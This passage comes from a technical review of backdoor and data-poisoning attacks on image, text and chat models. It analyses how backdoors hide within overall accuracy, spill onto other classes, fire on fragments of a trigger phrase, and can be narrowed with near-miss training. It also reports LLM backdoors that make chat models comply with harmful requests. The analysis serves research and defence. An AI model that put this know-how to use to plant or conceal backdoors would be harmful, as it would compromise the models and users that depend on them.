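The same three channels are missing at every setting, so their loss can explain at most about 3.2 of the 10.4 points lost at the most sensitive one. The other 7.2 come from the detector. The errors fit this explanation too. At that setting, the share of clean images with the correct class among the network's top five guesses fell only from 91.5% to 89.9%, as one would expect if the target class were moving into first place and the correct class dropping to second. By contrast, in MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet, where the missing path probably caused most of the damage, the median loss was 13.6 points for the top guess and 9.3 for the top five, so the correct class often fell out of the top five altogether.

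These figures probably overstate how much capacity a network loses to data poisoning. A network that trains on clean and poisoned examples together can adjust its weights to make room for the backdoor, while Qi and colleagues' victim networks had no chance to adjust.

### Drift from fine-tuning

Many attackers start from a finished model and train it further, which can change behavior that has nothing to do with the trigger. A formula in Zhang and colleagues' analysis shows how. They use it for a network that learns the backdoor first and the clean task second, but it applies equally to a clean model that an attacker fine-tunes. If the weights move only a little, the output on any input $x$ changes by

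$$\phi(x)^{\top}\big(\Phi\Phi^{\top}\big)^{-1}\Phi\,\tilde Y$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of the output on $x$ with respect to the weights, $\Phi$ contains the corresponding gradients for all the fine-tuning examples, and $\tilde Y$ contains the differences between the new labels and the old model's outputs.

Fine-tuning therefore changes the model's output on an input if that input's gradient overlaps with those of the fine-tuning examples, particularly examples the old model got "wrong". The old model gets poisoned examples "wrong" by design, because it gives the correct answer rather than the attacker's. Clean examples in the fine-tuning set help keep outputs the same on those examples and on similar inputs, but nothing does this for tasks missing from the set. This would explain why the in-context learning attacks described earlier mostly improved accuracy on the attacked task while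 some unrelated tasks got worse.

The same formula accounts for the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes, since ordinary data also contains examples that the old model answers differently.

### Can poison make a model better?

Some backdoored models score slightly higher on clean inputs than models trained without poison. One explanation is that the poison acts as a regularizer, which keeps a network from memorizing its training set and so helps it with new data. Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) suggested this in *Can You Hear It?* after planting backdoors in networks that recognize spoken words, using a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear, as the trigger. They ran each experiment 15 times, on 10-word and 30-word versions of the same dataset, with two convolutional networks (CNNs) and a recurrent network (an LSTM). The table gives average clean accuracy with no poison and with the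 smallest and largest amounts they report, which were 20 and 80 poisoned examples for the CNNs and 40 and 160 for the LSTM.

| Network | Words | No poison | Least poison | Most poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 10 | 90.13% | 90.22% | 90.14% |
| Large CNN | 10 | 95.71% | 95.82% | 95.85% |
| LSTM | 10 | 91.27% | 91.09% | 90.72% |
| Small CNN | 30 | 87.58% | 87.52% | 87.47% |
| Large CNN | 30 | 95.14% | 94.82% | 93.52% |
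| LSTM | 30 | 91.45% | 91.76% | 91.77% |

The gains are too small to support the explanation. The clean averages alone have standard errors of 0.14 points for the small CNN on 10 words, 0.11 for the large CNN on 10 words and 0.19 for the LSTM on 30 words, and none of the gains reaches twice its standard error. The pattern doesn't fit either, since a regularizer should help most when a large network has little data. The large CNN's gain on 10 words fits that, but the LSTM, which has the fewest weights of the three, gained on the larger dataset and lost on the smaller one. The clearest trend is that the large CNN got steadily worse on 30 words as the poison increased, although its results also varied widely. Koffas and colleagues say that the idea needs further investigation.

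Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers over a much wider range of poison rates. The clean network's accuracy was 93.76%. With a patch trigger, accuracy was 93.87% at a 1% poison rate, 93.65% at 10% and 93.22% at 50%. The small gain at 1% is well within the variation between seeds. With two other triggers, a blended image and a slight warping of the picture, accuracy also fell steadily as the poison rate rose.

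Clean accuracy can rise even when regularization from poisoned training data cannot be the cause. Qi and colleagues replaced paths in a face-recognition network without retraining it, and one of ten random replacements raised clean accuracy from 98.94% to 99.15%. The reported percentages fit a test set of about 470 photographs, so the gain would be one more photograph classified correctly.

Researchers could test the regularizer explanation directly by training models with the trigger added to the same number of examples as in the backdoored models, but with correct labels, and comparing them with backdoored and clean models over many seeds. If training on the correctly labeled examples helped just as much, the benefit would come from the added variety in the data and not from the backdoor.

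## Damage to single classes and groups that overall accuracy hides

Overall clean accuracy is an average over classes, so it can barely move while one class gets much worse. Let $R_c$ be the change in accuracy on class $c$ when an attacker plants a backdoor, that is, the backdoored model's clean accuracy on that class minus the clean control's. If class $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the test set, the change in overall accuracy is the weighted average

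$$\Delta A=\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c R_c$$

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, use this identity to describe two ways an average hides damage. The first is dilution. In a test set with equally many images of each of $C$ classes, every $w_c$ is $1/C$, so if one class loses $d$ points and the others don't change, overall accuracy falls by only $d/C$ points. The second is compensation, in which gains on some classes cancel losses on others. If each of the other classes instead gains $d/(C-1)$ points, overall accuracy doesn't change.

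Here is what happens when one class loses 20 points:

| Number of classes | Overall loss if no other class changes | Gain in every other class that would cancel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |

If a backdoor lowered accuracy on one class by 20 points, overall accuracy on a test set with ten equally sized classes would fall by 2 points. That would stand out from the ordinary variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.15 points for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks. With 100 classes, the overall fall would be 0.2 points, about as large as that variation. With 1,000, the network could stop recognizing the class altogether and lose at most 0.1 points overall.

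A small drop in overall accuracy is weak evidence that every class is unharmed. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of image backdoors, reports that clean accuracy fell by less than 1% in almost all cases. On a balanced dataset with 200 classes, a network could misclassify every image in one class and still lose less than 1% overall.

Khan and Abusaqer also report macro-F1, which scores each class on both missed examples and false alarms and then averages the scores with equal weight. It often stayed near its baseline in their backdoor experiments, but it can still hide damage to one class, because on a ten-class task each class counts for only a tenth of the average.

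### Wrong labels: harm to the source class or the target class?

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to source-class examples and labels them as the target class. This teaches the network a wrong association, so accuracy should fall most on the source class and may rise slightly on the target class, as in Seddik and Seddik's model.

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, measured how poisoning affects accuracy on single classes in CIFAR-10. They took an eighth of each class, added poisoned images, trained a network on a random half of the mixture, and measured its accuracy on all the clean images in the sample. In one attack, the poisoned images were airplanes with a small added pattern and the label "bird". As the number of poisoned images rose from zero to match the number of clean images in the source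 class (the class they were made from), accuracy on that class fell clearly. Average accuracy on the other nine classes stayed about the same, though that average could hide a small gain in the target class.

Jin and colleagues also trained networks on the full dataset, with 20% of the source class poisoned, but report only overall accuracy. For seven source–target pairs, it was 0.1 to 0.7 points lower than after training on clean data alone. The largest drop came from relabeling airplanes as birds. If that drop was entirely on airplanes, as the smaller experiment suggests it might be, accuracy on airplanes fell by 7 points.

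The traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues doesn't fit the prediction. The attack relabeled stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and with all three stickers the target class lost the most:

| Sticker | Stop (source) | Speed-limit (target) | Warning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% |
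| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% |

With the flower backdoor, a gain on warning signs offset a loss on speed-limit signs. The overall figures imply that speed-limit signs made up about 22% of the test set and warning signs about 47%. The 3.6-point loss on speed-limit signs therefore lowered overall accuracy by about 0.8 points, while the 2.1-point gain on warning signs raised it by about 1.0.

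The target class may have suffered because the sticker gave the network an easy way to recognize some of the examples labeled "speed limit", so it learned the ordinary features of these signs less well. The difference may also be due to chance. All three rows compare against the same clean network, and if that network happened to be unusually good at speed-limit signs, every backdoored network would look worse. A fourth network, which Gu and colleagues trained to give stickered signs random wrong labels, also scored below the clean one, at 83.2%. But if backdoors made no difference, the clean network would still have a one-in-five chance of being the best of the five. The 12-point drop with the bomb sticker is harder to explain by chance.

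Overall accuracy also hid losses in a backdoored network that Gu and colleagues retrained to classify Swedish traffic signs. On clean images, the network was 2.2 points more accurate overall than a control retrained the same way, but 3.9 points less accurate on prohibitory signs and 4.6 points less accurate on warning signs.

On an easier task, the changes to individual classes were tiny. Gu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, with a backdoor that makes it read any digit with the trigger as the next one. The largest increase in error on clean images of any digit was from 0.20% to 0.40%, or about two more misread images. The trigger was in a corner that is always dark in clean images, so it didn't overlap with natural features.

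### Correct labels: added images and altered images

Clean-label poisoning adds the trigger only to correctly labeled examples of the target class, so one might expect it to do little harm. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, studied such attacks on models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They point out that the model still learns the true pattern of the class from these examples, so it can ignore the trigger. This also makes the backdoor weak. On one citation dataset, four existing methods reached attack success rates of only 22% to 71% with 100 poisoned nodes.

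To make the network rely on the trigger, some attackers first distort the poisoned images so that their natural features are less useful. An airplane might become slightly bird-like but keep the label "airplane". When Jin and colleagues added such images to their CIFAR-10 samples, accuracy on the target class rose, but accuracy on the other classes and total clean accuracy fell. They attribute this to the distorted images acting as hard examples of airplanes, which help the network recognize ordinary airplanes but also make it more likely to mistake a clean bird for one.

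Class size may also have pushed the network toward the target label. Jin and colleagues added the poisoned images to the clean ones, so the target class had up to twice as many training images as any other class.

Yu and colleagues found the opposite effect on the target class. They altered between 1,000 and 4,000 of the 5,000 airplane images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Their nine triggers were random noise, a blend with an image from another class, and a trigger of their own design, each at three strengths. The table averages the results over the nine triggers, and the first row shows their clean network.

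| Poisoned images | Overall accuracy | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| 3,000 | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| 4,000 | 89.4% | 88.1% |

Yu and colleagues rounded each result to a whole percentage point, so small differences between neighboring rows mean little. The downward trend is more reliable because target-class accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points with all nine triggers as the number of poisoned images rose from 1,000 to 4,000.

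The results probably disagree because Yu and colleagues altered existing images, while Jin and colleagues added new ones. With 4,000 altered images, the network has only 1,000 clean airplanes to learn from, and it can recognize the others partly by their trigger. Jin and colleagues kept every clean airplane in the training set. Which class loses accuracy therefore depends on whether the attacker replaces clean examples and how much the poisoned ones still look like their class, as well as on whether the attack is clean-label.

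The target class lost the most accuracy in Yu and colleagues' experiment but accounted for little of the overall loss. With 4,000 poisoned images, its accuracy was 5.9 points below the clean network's, which lowers the ten-class average by about 0.6 points. Overall accuracy fell by 3.6 points, so the other nine classes must have lost about 3.3 points each on average.

At more typical poison rates, their results are too coarse to show which classes lose more accuracy. When they poisoned 1% of the training set, or a tenth of the target class, both target-class and overall accuracy fell by 1 or 2 points in each of three networks.

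### Worst-class and tail loss

Song and colleagues propose two measures that don't let gains cancel losses. They first define the loss on each class as $D_c=\max(0,-R_c)$, which is zero if the class improved. The worst-class loss is the largest of these values. The tail loss is the average over the worst-hit fifth of the classes, or the 20 worst in a 100-class dataset. The general formula also covers numbers of classes that aren't divisible by five:

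$$D_{\text{tail}}=\min_{\eta}\left[\eta+\frac{1}{0.2\,C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\max(0,D_c-\eta)\right]$$

The tail loss shows whether the damage is confined to one class. If one class out of 100 loses 30 points, the worst-class loss is 30 and the tail loss is 1.5. If 20 classes lose 30 points each, both measures are 30.

Song and colleagues used these measures to study the removal of backdoors. They compared each backdoored network with the same network after a defender had repaired it, so $R_c$ is the change caused by the repair. Their results show how much damage overall accuracy can hide, but they don't measure the damage caused by planting a backdoor.

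In one case, a method called D3 repaired a CIFAR-100 network by retraining it while pushing its weights away from their backdoored values. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points across three repetitions. The 20 classes in the tail lost an average of 11.1 points, so the other 80 must have gained an average of about 3.7 points each for overall accuracy to rise.

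In another CIFAR-100 case, a repair that removes suspicious neurons lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy on the backdoor's target class by 52. Because the target class is only one of 100, it contributed just 0.52 points to the overall fall. Checking the target class would have caught this damage, but it often would not have found the worst-hit class. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target class was not the worst hit in any repetition.

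These measures would work equally well for planting a backdoor, with a matched clean network as the point of comparison instead of the network before repair. They need a baseline, because with 100 classes, some class will do badly by chance. Suppose two clean CIFAR-100 networks are equally accurate, but on 20% of test images exactly one of them is right. With 100 test images per class, chance would produce a worst-class loss of about 11 points and a tail loss of about 6. A worst-class loss of 25 points would stand out, but the smallest that Song and colleagues report on this dataset, 9 points, would not. Measuring the same losses between pairs of clean networks would give the right baseline.

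### Rare classes

A rare class is probably at greater risk than a common one, and damage to it is harder to see. The German traffic-sign dataset that Jin and colleagues used has between 150 and 1,500 training images per class. If an attacker adds 100 stickered copies of a sign with the wrong label, they make up 40% of the images that look like that sign if it is the rarest, but only 6% if it is the most common. The rare class has far fewer clean examples to correct the false association. If it is also rare in the test set, damage to it barely changes overall accuracy. A class with 60 of the 12,630 test images could lose half its accuracy and lower the overall figure by less than 0.25 points.

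There is little evidence on whether this happens. Song and colleagues' results on the same traffic signs are relevant, but they also concern repair rather than planting. After one repair, the worst-hit class lost 25 points of accuracy, even though overall accuracy rose by 0.69 points and accuracy with every class weighted equally rose by 0.14. To learn what planting does to rare classes, researchers would have to vary the size of the source and target classes while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

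### Demographic groups

The evidence on demographic groups is also thin, and much of it comes from attacks where harm to a group is the goal rather than a side effect. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes such attacks, which use no trigger. In one test on census data, the attack lowered accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%.

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) measured how backdoors affect the gap between a toxic-comment classifier's accuracy on comments about Jewish topics and its accuracy on other comments. Without a backdoor, the gap was 2.67 points. On clean comments, it was 3.87 points with one ordinary backdoor, which treated both groups alike, and 1.96 with another. The two attacks have identical reported results on triggered comments, so they may be nearly the same attack, in which case the difference between 3.87 and 1.96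 is probably mostly chance. These results don't show that ordinary backdoors widen the gap.

The main attack in *BadFair* is meant to make a model discriminate between groups only when the trigger is present, so any wider gap between groups on clean comments is a side effect. The attacker adds the trigger to comments from both groups but changes the labels only for the target group. Xue and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets with three language models each, comparing groups by religion, gender or region. The gap on clean inputs grew in all nine combinations, by 0.14 to 0.98 points, or about half a point on average. If the attack had no effect on the gap, all nine changes would go in the same direction only about once in 256 times, so this small effect is probably real.

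A gap between groups is also an incomplete measure of harm. *Anchoring Bias* (2026), which describes a similar attack on models that take both images and text, defines the attacker's goal as a gap near zero on clean inputs and a large one on triggered inputs. But if accuracy falls from 92% to 86% for one group and from 89% to 85% for another, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1 even though both groups are worse off. Reporting each group's accuracy before and after the attack would show both losses.

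Some of the groups at risk may have no label. In Zhang, Ma and Dai's attack, the attacker poisons the members of the target class that are hardest for a clean model to classify, because their natural features compete least with the trigger. The model would then learn to recognize unusual members of the class by the trigger, and it may classify them less accurately when the trigger is absent. On one citation dataset, overall clean accuracy fell only from 83.78% to 83.59%, but accuracy on those unusual members could have fallen much more.

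## Backdoors that fire on inputs the attacker did not choose

A backdoor's trigger may work on inputs from classes the attacker did not intend, or its payload may appear when an input contains only something similar to the trigger, such as a sentence that shares half its words with the trigger phrase. The two usual scores, attack success rate and clean accuracy, do not measure either problem. Attack success rate is computed only with the exact trigger on the intended inputs, and clean accuracy is computed on inputs that rarely contain anything like the trigger.

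### Collateral damage to other classes

The automobile-to-truck attack by Xiang and colleagues, described earlier, also made classifiers label images from other classes "truck" when they carried the pattern, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. One of the two patterns changed four pixels, each in a single color channel. The other was a faint chessboard across the whole image that shifted the affected pixels by about 0.5% of their range. To measure this effect, the researchers added each classifier's pattern to 1,000 clean test images from each of the eight other classes and counted how many it labeled "truck". With 25 classifiers per pattern, this gave 200 rates per pattern, which they published as histograms.

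*UMD* (2023) reports the same effect in ten more attacks on CIFAR-10, each with one randomly chosen source class and target class. When the trigger was present, images from several classes other than the source and target were classified as the target class more than 80% of the time.

The training data doesn't rule this out, because it contains automobiles with the pattern, labeled "truck", and automobiles without it, labeled "automobile", but no frogs with the pattern. The rules "the pattern means truck" and "the pattern on an automobile means truck" fit these examples equally well, and the first is simpler. But if the network had learned only the simpler rule, it would classify every image with the pattern as a truck, and the rate at which it did so varied a lot between classes. Xiang and colleagues attribute these errors to resemblance to the source class, which would explain the variation.

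A later experiment supports them. In *L-RED* (2020), Xiang, Miller and Kesidis defined collateral damage relative to ordinary confusion between classes. For a class $s$ outside the attack, a target class $t$ and a pattern $v$, the quantity of interest is

$$P\big(f(x+v)=t\mid s\big)-P\big(f(x)=t\mid s\big)$$

and the class suffers collateral damage if this is significantly above zero. They trained ten classifiers with a small square pattern that turned airplanes into automobiles. If the pattern simply added a fixed amount to the automobile score, the worst-hit class should have been trucks, which look most like automobiles. Instead it was birds and ships that suffered more than the other classes. Like airplanes, they often appear against sky or water. This fits the idea that resemblance to the source class matters, but a small square may also just be easier to detect on a smooth background.

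Collateral damage makes an attack that poisons one source class look like an attack that poisons several. Xiang and colleagues' detector takes each pair of classes and searches for the smallest change that moves most images of one class into the other. An abnormally small change suggests a backdoor. If the attacker poisons only automobiles but the pattern also moves horses to "truck", the detector will find a small change for both classes, and that result won't show which one the attacker poisoned. With the chessboard pattern, the detector flagged all 25 classifiers and always found the right target class, but it named the wrong source class in two. With either pattern, images from every class it wrongly named as a source were classified as "truck" more than 88.4% of the time when the attacker's pattern was present.

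The detector in *UMD* caught eight of the ten attacks on a single pair of classes, even though it always selects at least two pairs. The paper attributes this to collateral damage, which creates pairs beyond the one the attacker chose.

Collateral damage probably reached some classes in most of Xiang and colleagues' 25 classifiers with the one-source chessboard attack, but all classes in only a few. Neural Cleanse, an earlier detector, looks for one trigger that sends inputs from all the other classes to the target class. Its standard version caught only 4 of these 25 classifiers, though it caught all 25 classifiers in which the attacker had poisoned all nine other classes.

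### Parts of a trigger phrase

Text backdoors often respond to fragments of their trigger. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a film-review classifier, with a whole sentence as its trigger. They then inserted parts of that sentence into reviews from outside the target class and counted how many the model assigned to that class.

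| Inserted text | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence: "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend" | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.9% | 94.4% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.8% | 39.6% |

Reviewers often write sentences like these, yet the backdoored model's clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for the clean model. The rates in the table apply only to reviews that contain the fragment. If one review in 1,000 contained it and the backdoor changed the label of 94% of those, accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 points.

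Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention scores, which show how much weight each word gets in the final decision. In the backdoored model, nearly all the weight was spread across the words of the trigger sentence. A fragment of that sentence still received a large share, so the backdoor may fire once enough of the words are present.

Similar results hold for newer language models. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that make two chat models comply with harmful requests, and tested ten alternatives to each trigger on 50 requests. They conclude that the trigger "is not unique". All the alternatives were pieces of the original, so the finding is narrower than that phrase suggests. Some of their compliance rates were:

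| Original trigger | Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | Whole trigger | 70% | 50% |
| | "BadM" | 32% | 48% |
| | "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | Whole trigger | 66% | 38% |
| | "OpenAI" | 64% | 44% |
| | "Dis" | 36% | 24% |
| "Current year: 2024" | Whole trigger | 66% | 58% |
| | "Current year:" | 58% | 60% |
| | "Cur" | 30% | 22% |

With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the cases where a fragment scored higher than the full trigger are not evidence that the fragment works better. The comparison also lacks a baseline with no trigger, and backdoored models sometimes comply with harmful requests without one. For "BadMagic" on Qwen, the 6% for "gic" suggests that the baseline is low, so the 48% for "BadM" is probably real activation. On Llama, no fragment of any trigger scored below 30%, so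 the baseline could be close to that, and the 32% for "BadM" may not reflect activation. The most worrying fragment is "OpenAI", an ordinary word that worked about as well as the full trigger on both models.

How often a backdoor misfires in ordinary use depends on how often people write something close to the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured the false-trigger rate of backdoored agents (language models that use software tools) on 5,000 general-purpose queries. The rate was 0.8% to 1.2% with a one-word trigger, depending on the model, 0.2% to 0.3% with two words, and 0.1% with five. At these rates, an agent that handles 100,000 queries a day would misfire about 1,000 times a day with a one-word trigger and 100 times with a five-word one. The rate could be much higher than these averages for queries that contain four of the five words, and for users who work on the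 trigger's subject.

### How near-misses narrow the trigger

An attacker can make a backdoor more precise by adding near-misses to the training data, meaning examples that contain something close to the trigger but keep their correct labels. A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose the trigger is three words, and the model fires when the score

$$z=b+a\,(w_1+w_2+w_3)$$

is positive, where each $w_i$ is 1 if that word is present and 0 if not. Training asks for a score of at least 1 on poisoned examples, which contain all three words, and at most −1 on correctly labeled ones.

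- **Without near-misses,** the correctly labeled examples contain none of the words. The smallest weight that satisfies both conditions is $a=2/3$, with $b=-1$. An input with two of the three words scores 1/3, so the backdoor fires on it.
- **With near-misses** that contain two of the words, the smallest weight is $a=2$, with $b=-5$. Two words now score −1 and the backdoor stays silent, while all three still score 1.

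Ordinary clean examples teach the model how to behave when the trigger is completely absent, but not how much of the trigger should activate the backdoor. Training on near-misses, which contain only part of the trigger, teaches the model where that boundary lies.

Yang and colleagues used this idea in their own attack. The trigger was the combination of "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and the near-misses were reviews containing any two of these words. The near-misses had to come from both classes, because if they had all been negative reviews, for instance, the model could have learned that "friends" plus "cinema" means "negative", which would be a second backdoor.

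The average activation rate for five fragments of the trigger sentence fell from 63.9% to 8.4%, while attack success stayed at about 96%. Little false activation remained, since the clean model also assigned 6% to 7% of such reviews to the target class. On four other datasets, the average rate for fragments fell from 55–99% to 4–10%. Training on near-misses may not explain the whole drop, because the new attack also changed only the weights that represent the three trigger words.

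The new trigger was also broader in one respect, because any sentence with all three words activated it. Four differently worded sentences each succeeded about 96% of the time. Near-misses rule out only the accidental activations that the attacker anticipated, so a reviewer who happens to mention going to the cinema with friends at the weekend would still set it off.

In images, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, call altered triggers that still work "fuzzy triggers", and they measure a backdoor's precision with a score called exclusivity:

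$$\text{Excl}=1-\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_{\max}\rVert}{\lVert\delta_b\rVert}\right)^{r\sqrt N}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change to the trigger that leaves the backdoor working, $\delta_b$ is the largest change that the pixel values allow, $r$ is the range of those values and $N$ is the number of pixels in the trigger. A score near 1 means that only the exact trigger works, and a score near 0 means that almost any pattern in its place also works. The exponent makes scores hard to compare between triggers of different sizes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the backdoor still works when the trigger is changed by up to 90% of the largest possible change, a 3-by-3 patch scores 0.27, but a pattern covering a 32-by-32 image scores 0.97.

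Qiu and colleagues raise exclusivity by training on images that carry fuzzy triggers and correct labels, and they report almost no loss of attack success or clean accuracy. But they point out that a very exclusive trigger is fragile. An attacker who wants a sticker to work in rain, at an angle and at dusk needs the model to respond to many versions of it, and some of those versions may appear in other inputs by accident.

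Training on near-misses should also limit collateral damage. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding the pattern to images from every class outside the attack and labeling them correctly. For example, an image of a frog with the pattern and the label "frog" contradicts the rule that the pattern always means "truck".

### When the trigger is a concept

A trigger can also be an idea that many phrases express, and the backdoor then tends to fire on related ideas too. For one set of backdoors in ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. The attacker wants the backdoor to work for new ways of naming Biden, but on Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%.

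That figure should be compared with a high baseline. When Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of random tokens on a Llama-3.1-8B model with a refusal backdoor, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests with the median token. Better evidence comes from their measurements of how strongly the input is coupled to the weights that produce refusals. Trump's and Obama's names cut this coupling to between 14% and 22% of its level without a trigger, while most of the random tokens with high success rates left it above 80%. The two names therefore seem to work the same way as the planted trigger.

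To learn the trigger, the model has to find a feature that the training phrases share and the clean examples lack. That feature could be "Biden", but it could also be "US president" or "politician". The clean examples were the same requests without any trigger phrase, so training on them did not favor the narrowest of these. Two of the three sample phrases, "POTUS" and "Commander-in-Chief", even favored a broader trigger, because they are titles that Trump and Obama have also held. Names that a model represents in similar ways will also have overlapping gradients, so training on one changes the response to the others, as in the earlier fine-tuning formula.

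Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor generalized to prominent US political figures. Both names they report belong to presidents, so the category could be narrower. Testing the names of senators, foreign presidents and celebrities would show how far the backdoor generalizes.

For two of their other triggers, the clean examples contrasted better with the poisoned ones. For the date trigger, poisoned prompts gave the year as 2027 and clean ones gave it as 2026, so the model had to use the year to tell them apart. For the backdoor against Elon Musk, the clean examples were similar prompts about other subjects, with neutral answers. The measured false activation rate on prompts that did not mention Musk was 0% to 3%. But the scoring counted only negative remarks about Musk himself, so a model that also disparaged other executives could still have scored 0%.

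### A side effect or a broader backdoor?

Suppose an auditor finds a model that complies with harmful requests whenever a prompt names a US president. If the attacker wanted only Biden's name to work, the response to Obama's name is a side effect. But the weights could be identical if the attacker wanted every president's name to work, and then that response is part of the payload. ToxScreen can count the response to Trump and Obama as a side effect because the researchers know what they intended.

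The training data would help an auditor who had it. Correctly labeled near-misses suggest that the attacker was trying to keep the trigger narrow, and poisoned examples from many classes suggest a broad target. The model's behavior is weaker evidence, though an even response across a category points to a deliberate choice. When Xiang and colleagues poisoned all nine classes other than "truck", the average success rate was 99.0%, so every class must have been above about 91%. Collateral damage from their one-source attacks was much less even but could still exceed 88% for a single class.

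Some attackers deliberately choose a whole category of inputs as the trigger. One ToxScreen trigger is any prompt written in Gen-Z slang, so many people would set off the backdoor just by writing as they normally do. This is not a side effect, because the attacker intended it, but those users are affected all the same.

It's also unclear how much of the response to such broad triggers comes from the backdoor. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied triggers consisting of a writing style or a sentence structure, and found that the backdoor was not the main reason for their high success rates. They propose subtracting the clean model's success rate from the backdoored model's. If rewriting reviews in an archaic style makes a backdoored model misread 80% of them and a clean model misread 60%, the backdoor accounts for only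 20 percentage points. For the "Joe Biden" backdoor, the equivalent test would be to give the matched clean control the same prompts with Trump's and Obama's names.

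## Odd behavior when a backdoored model is reused for another task

People who need a language model for a narrow job, such as sorting customer emails, usually don't train one from scratch. They download a pretrained encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers summarizing it, and add a small output layer (the head) that turns those numbers into labels. An attacker who backdoors an encoder to misclassify film reviews can't know which heads users will add later. The trigger still changes the encoder's output, and each new head turns the changed output into a label the attacker did not choose. If that label is abnormal, it is a backdoor complication, the side effect introduced earlier.

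### The experiment

In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang and colleagues measured complications in four steps:

1. In 1% of the training examples for the attacked task, replace the first word with a trigger ("Bolshevik", "Trump" or "Twitter") and change the label to the target.
2. Add a head to an honest encoder, train all the weights on this data, then remove the head.
3. Playing the part of the user, add a new head for a different task and train only the head on clean data. The encoder stays frozen, which saves memory and computing time.
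4. Run test texts through the adapted model with and without the trigger as the first word, and compare how often the model gives each label.

The experiments used four encoders, BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5, with 110 to 220 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The attacked task was either judging the sentiment of film reviews or sorting news into four topics, and whichever of the two was not attacked served as an unrelated task. The other unrelated tasks were sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and labeling texts as female, male or gender-neutral.

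The sentiment backdoors did very well on the usual measures. Attack success was at least 99.46%, and clean accuracy was at most 1.2 points below that of the model without a backdoor.

### Measuring the shift

The clearest case is the BERT encoder mentioned earlier, which labeled 99.88% of encyclopedia entries "Animal" when they contained the trigger, but only 6.09% of the same entries without it.

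Zhang and colleagues measure the size of such a shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P(k)\ln\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of triggered texts that receive label $k$, and $Q(k)$ is the share of clean texts that do. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. For the BERT model, only two labels contribute:

| Label | Triggered share $P$ | Clean share $Q$ | $\ln(P/Q)$ | $P\ln(P/Q)$ |
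|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.9988 | 0.0609 | 2.797 | 2.794 |
| Company | 0.0011 | 0.0398 | −3.589 | −0.004 |
| The other 12 | 0 | 0.8992 | – | 0 |

The sum is 2.790. Zhang and colleagues report 2.7886, presumably because they used unrounded shares. Since $e^{2.79}$ is about 16, a typical triggered text receives a label that is about 16 times as common with the trigger as without it.

KL values from different tasks aren't directly comparable. If every triggered text gets the same label, a complete collapse, the divergence is $\ln(1/q)$, where $q$ is that label's share on clean texts. A complete collapse scores 0.69 on a task with two equally common labels and 2.64 on a task with 14. A T5 model scored 3.80 on the encyclopedia task by labeling every triggered entry "Company". The score is high because T5 had used that label for only 2.23% of clean entries, not because the collapse was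 much more complete than BERT's.

The measure also misses changes that cancel out. If a trigger switched the model's label from "spam" to "legitimate" on 100 messages and from "legitimate" to "spam" on 100 others, the divergence would be zero.

### How common the collapse is

The Animal case is one of the most extreme. For each of the 24 sentiment backdoors that Zhang and colleagues tested, the table gives the largest share of triggered encyclopedia entries assigned to any one label. An even split would give each label 7%.

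| Encoder | Payload | "Bolshevik" | "Trump" | "Twitter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Positive | 97% | 81% | 100% |
| BERT | Negative | 61% | 100% | 41% |
| BART | Positive | 12% | 12% | 25% |
| BART | Negative | 93% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-2 | Positive | 97% | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | Negative | 65% | 99% | 96% |
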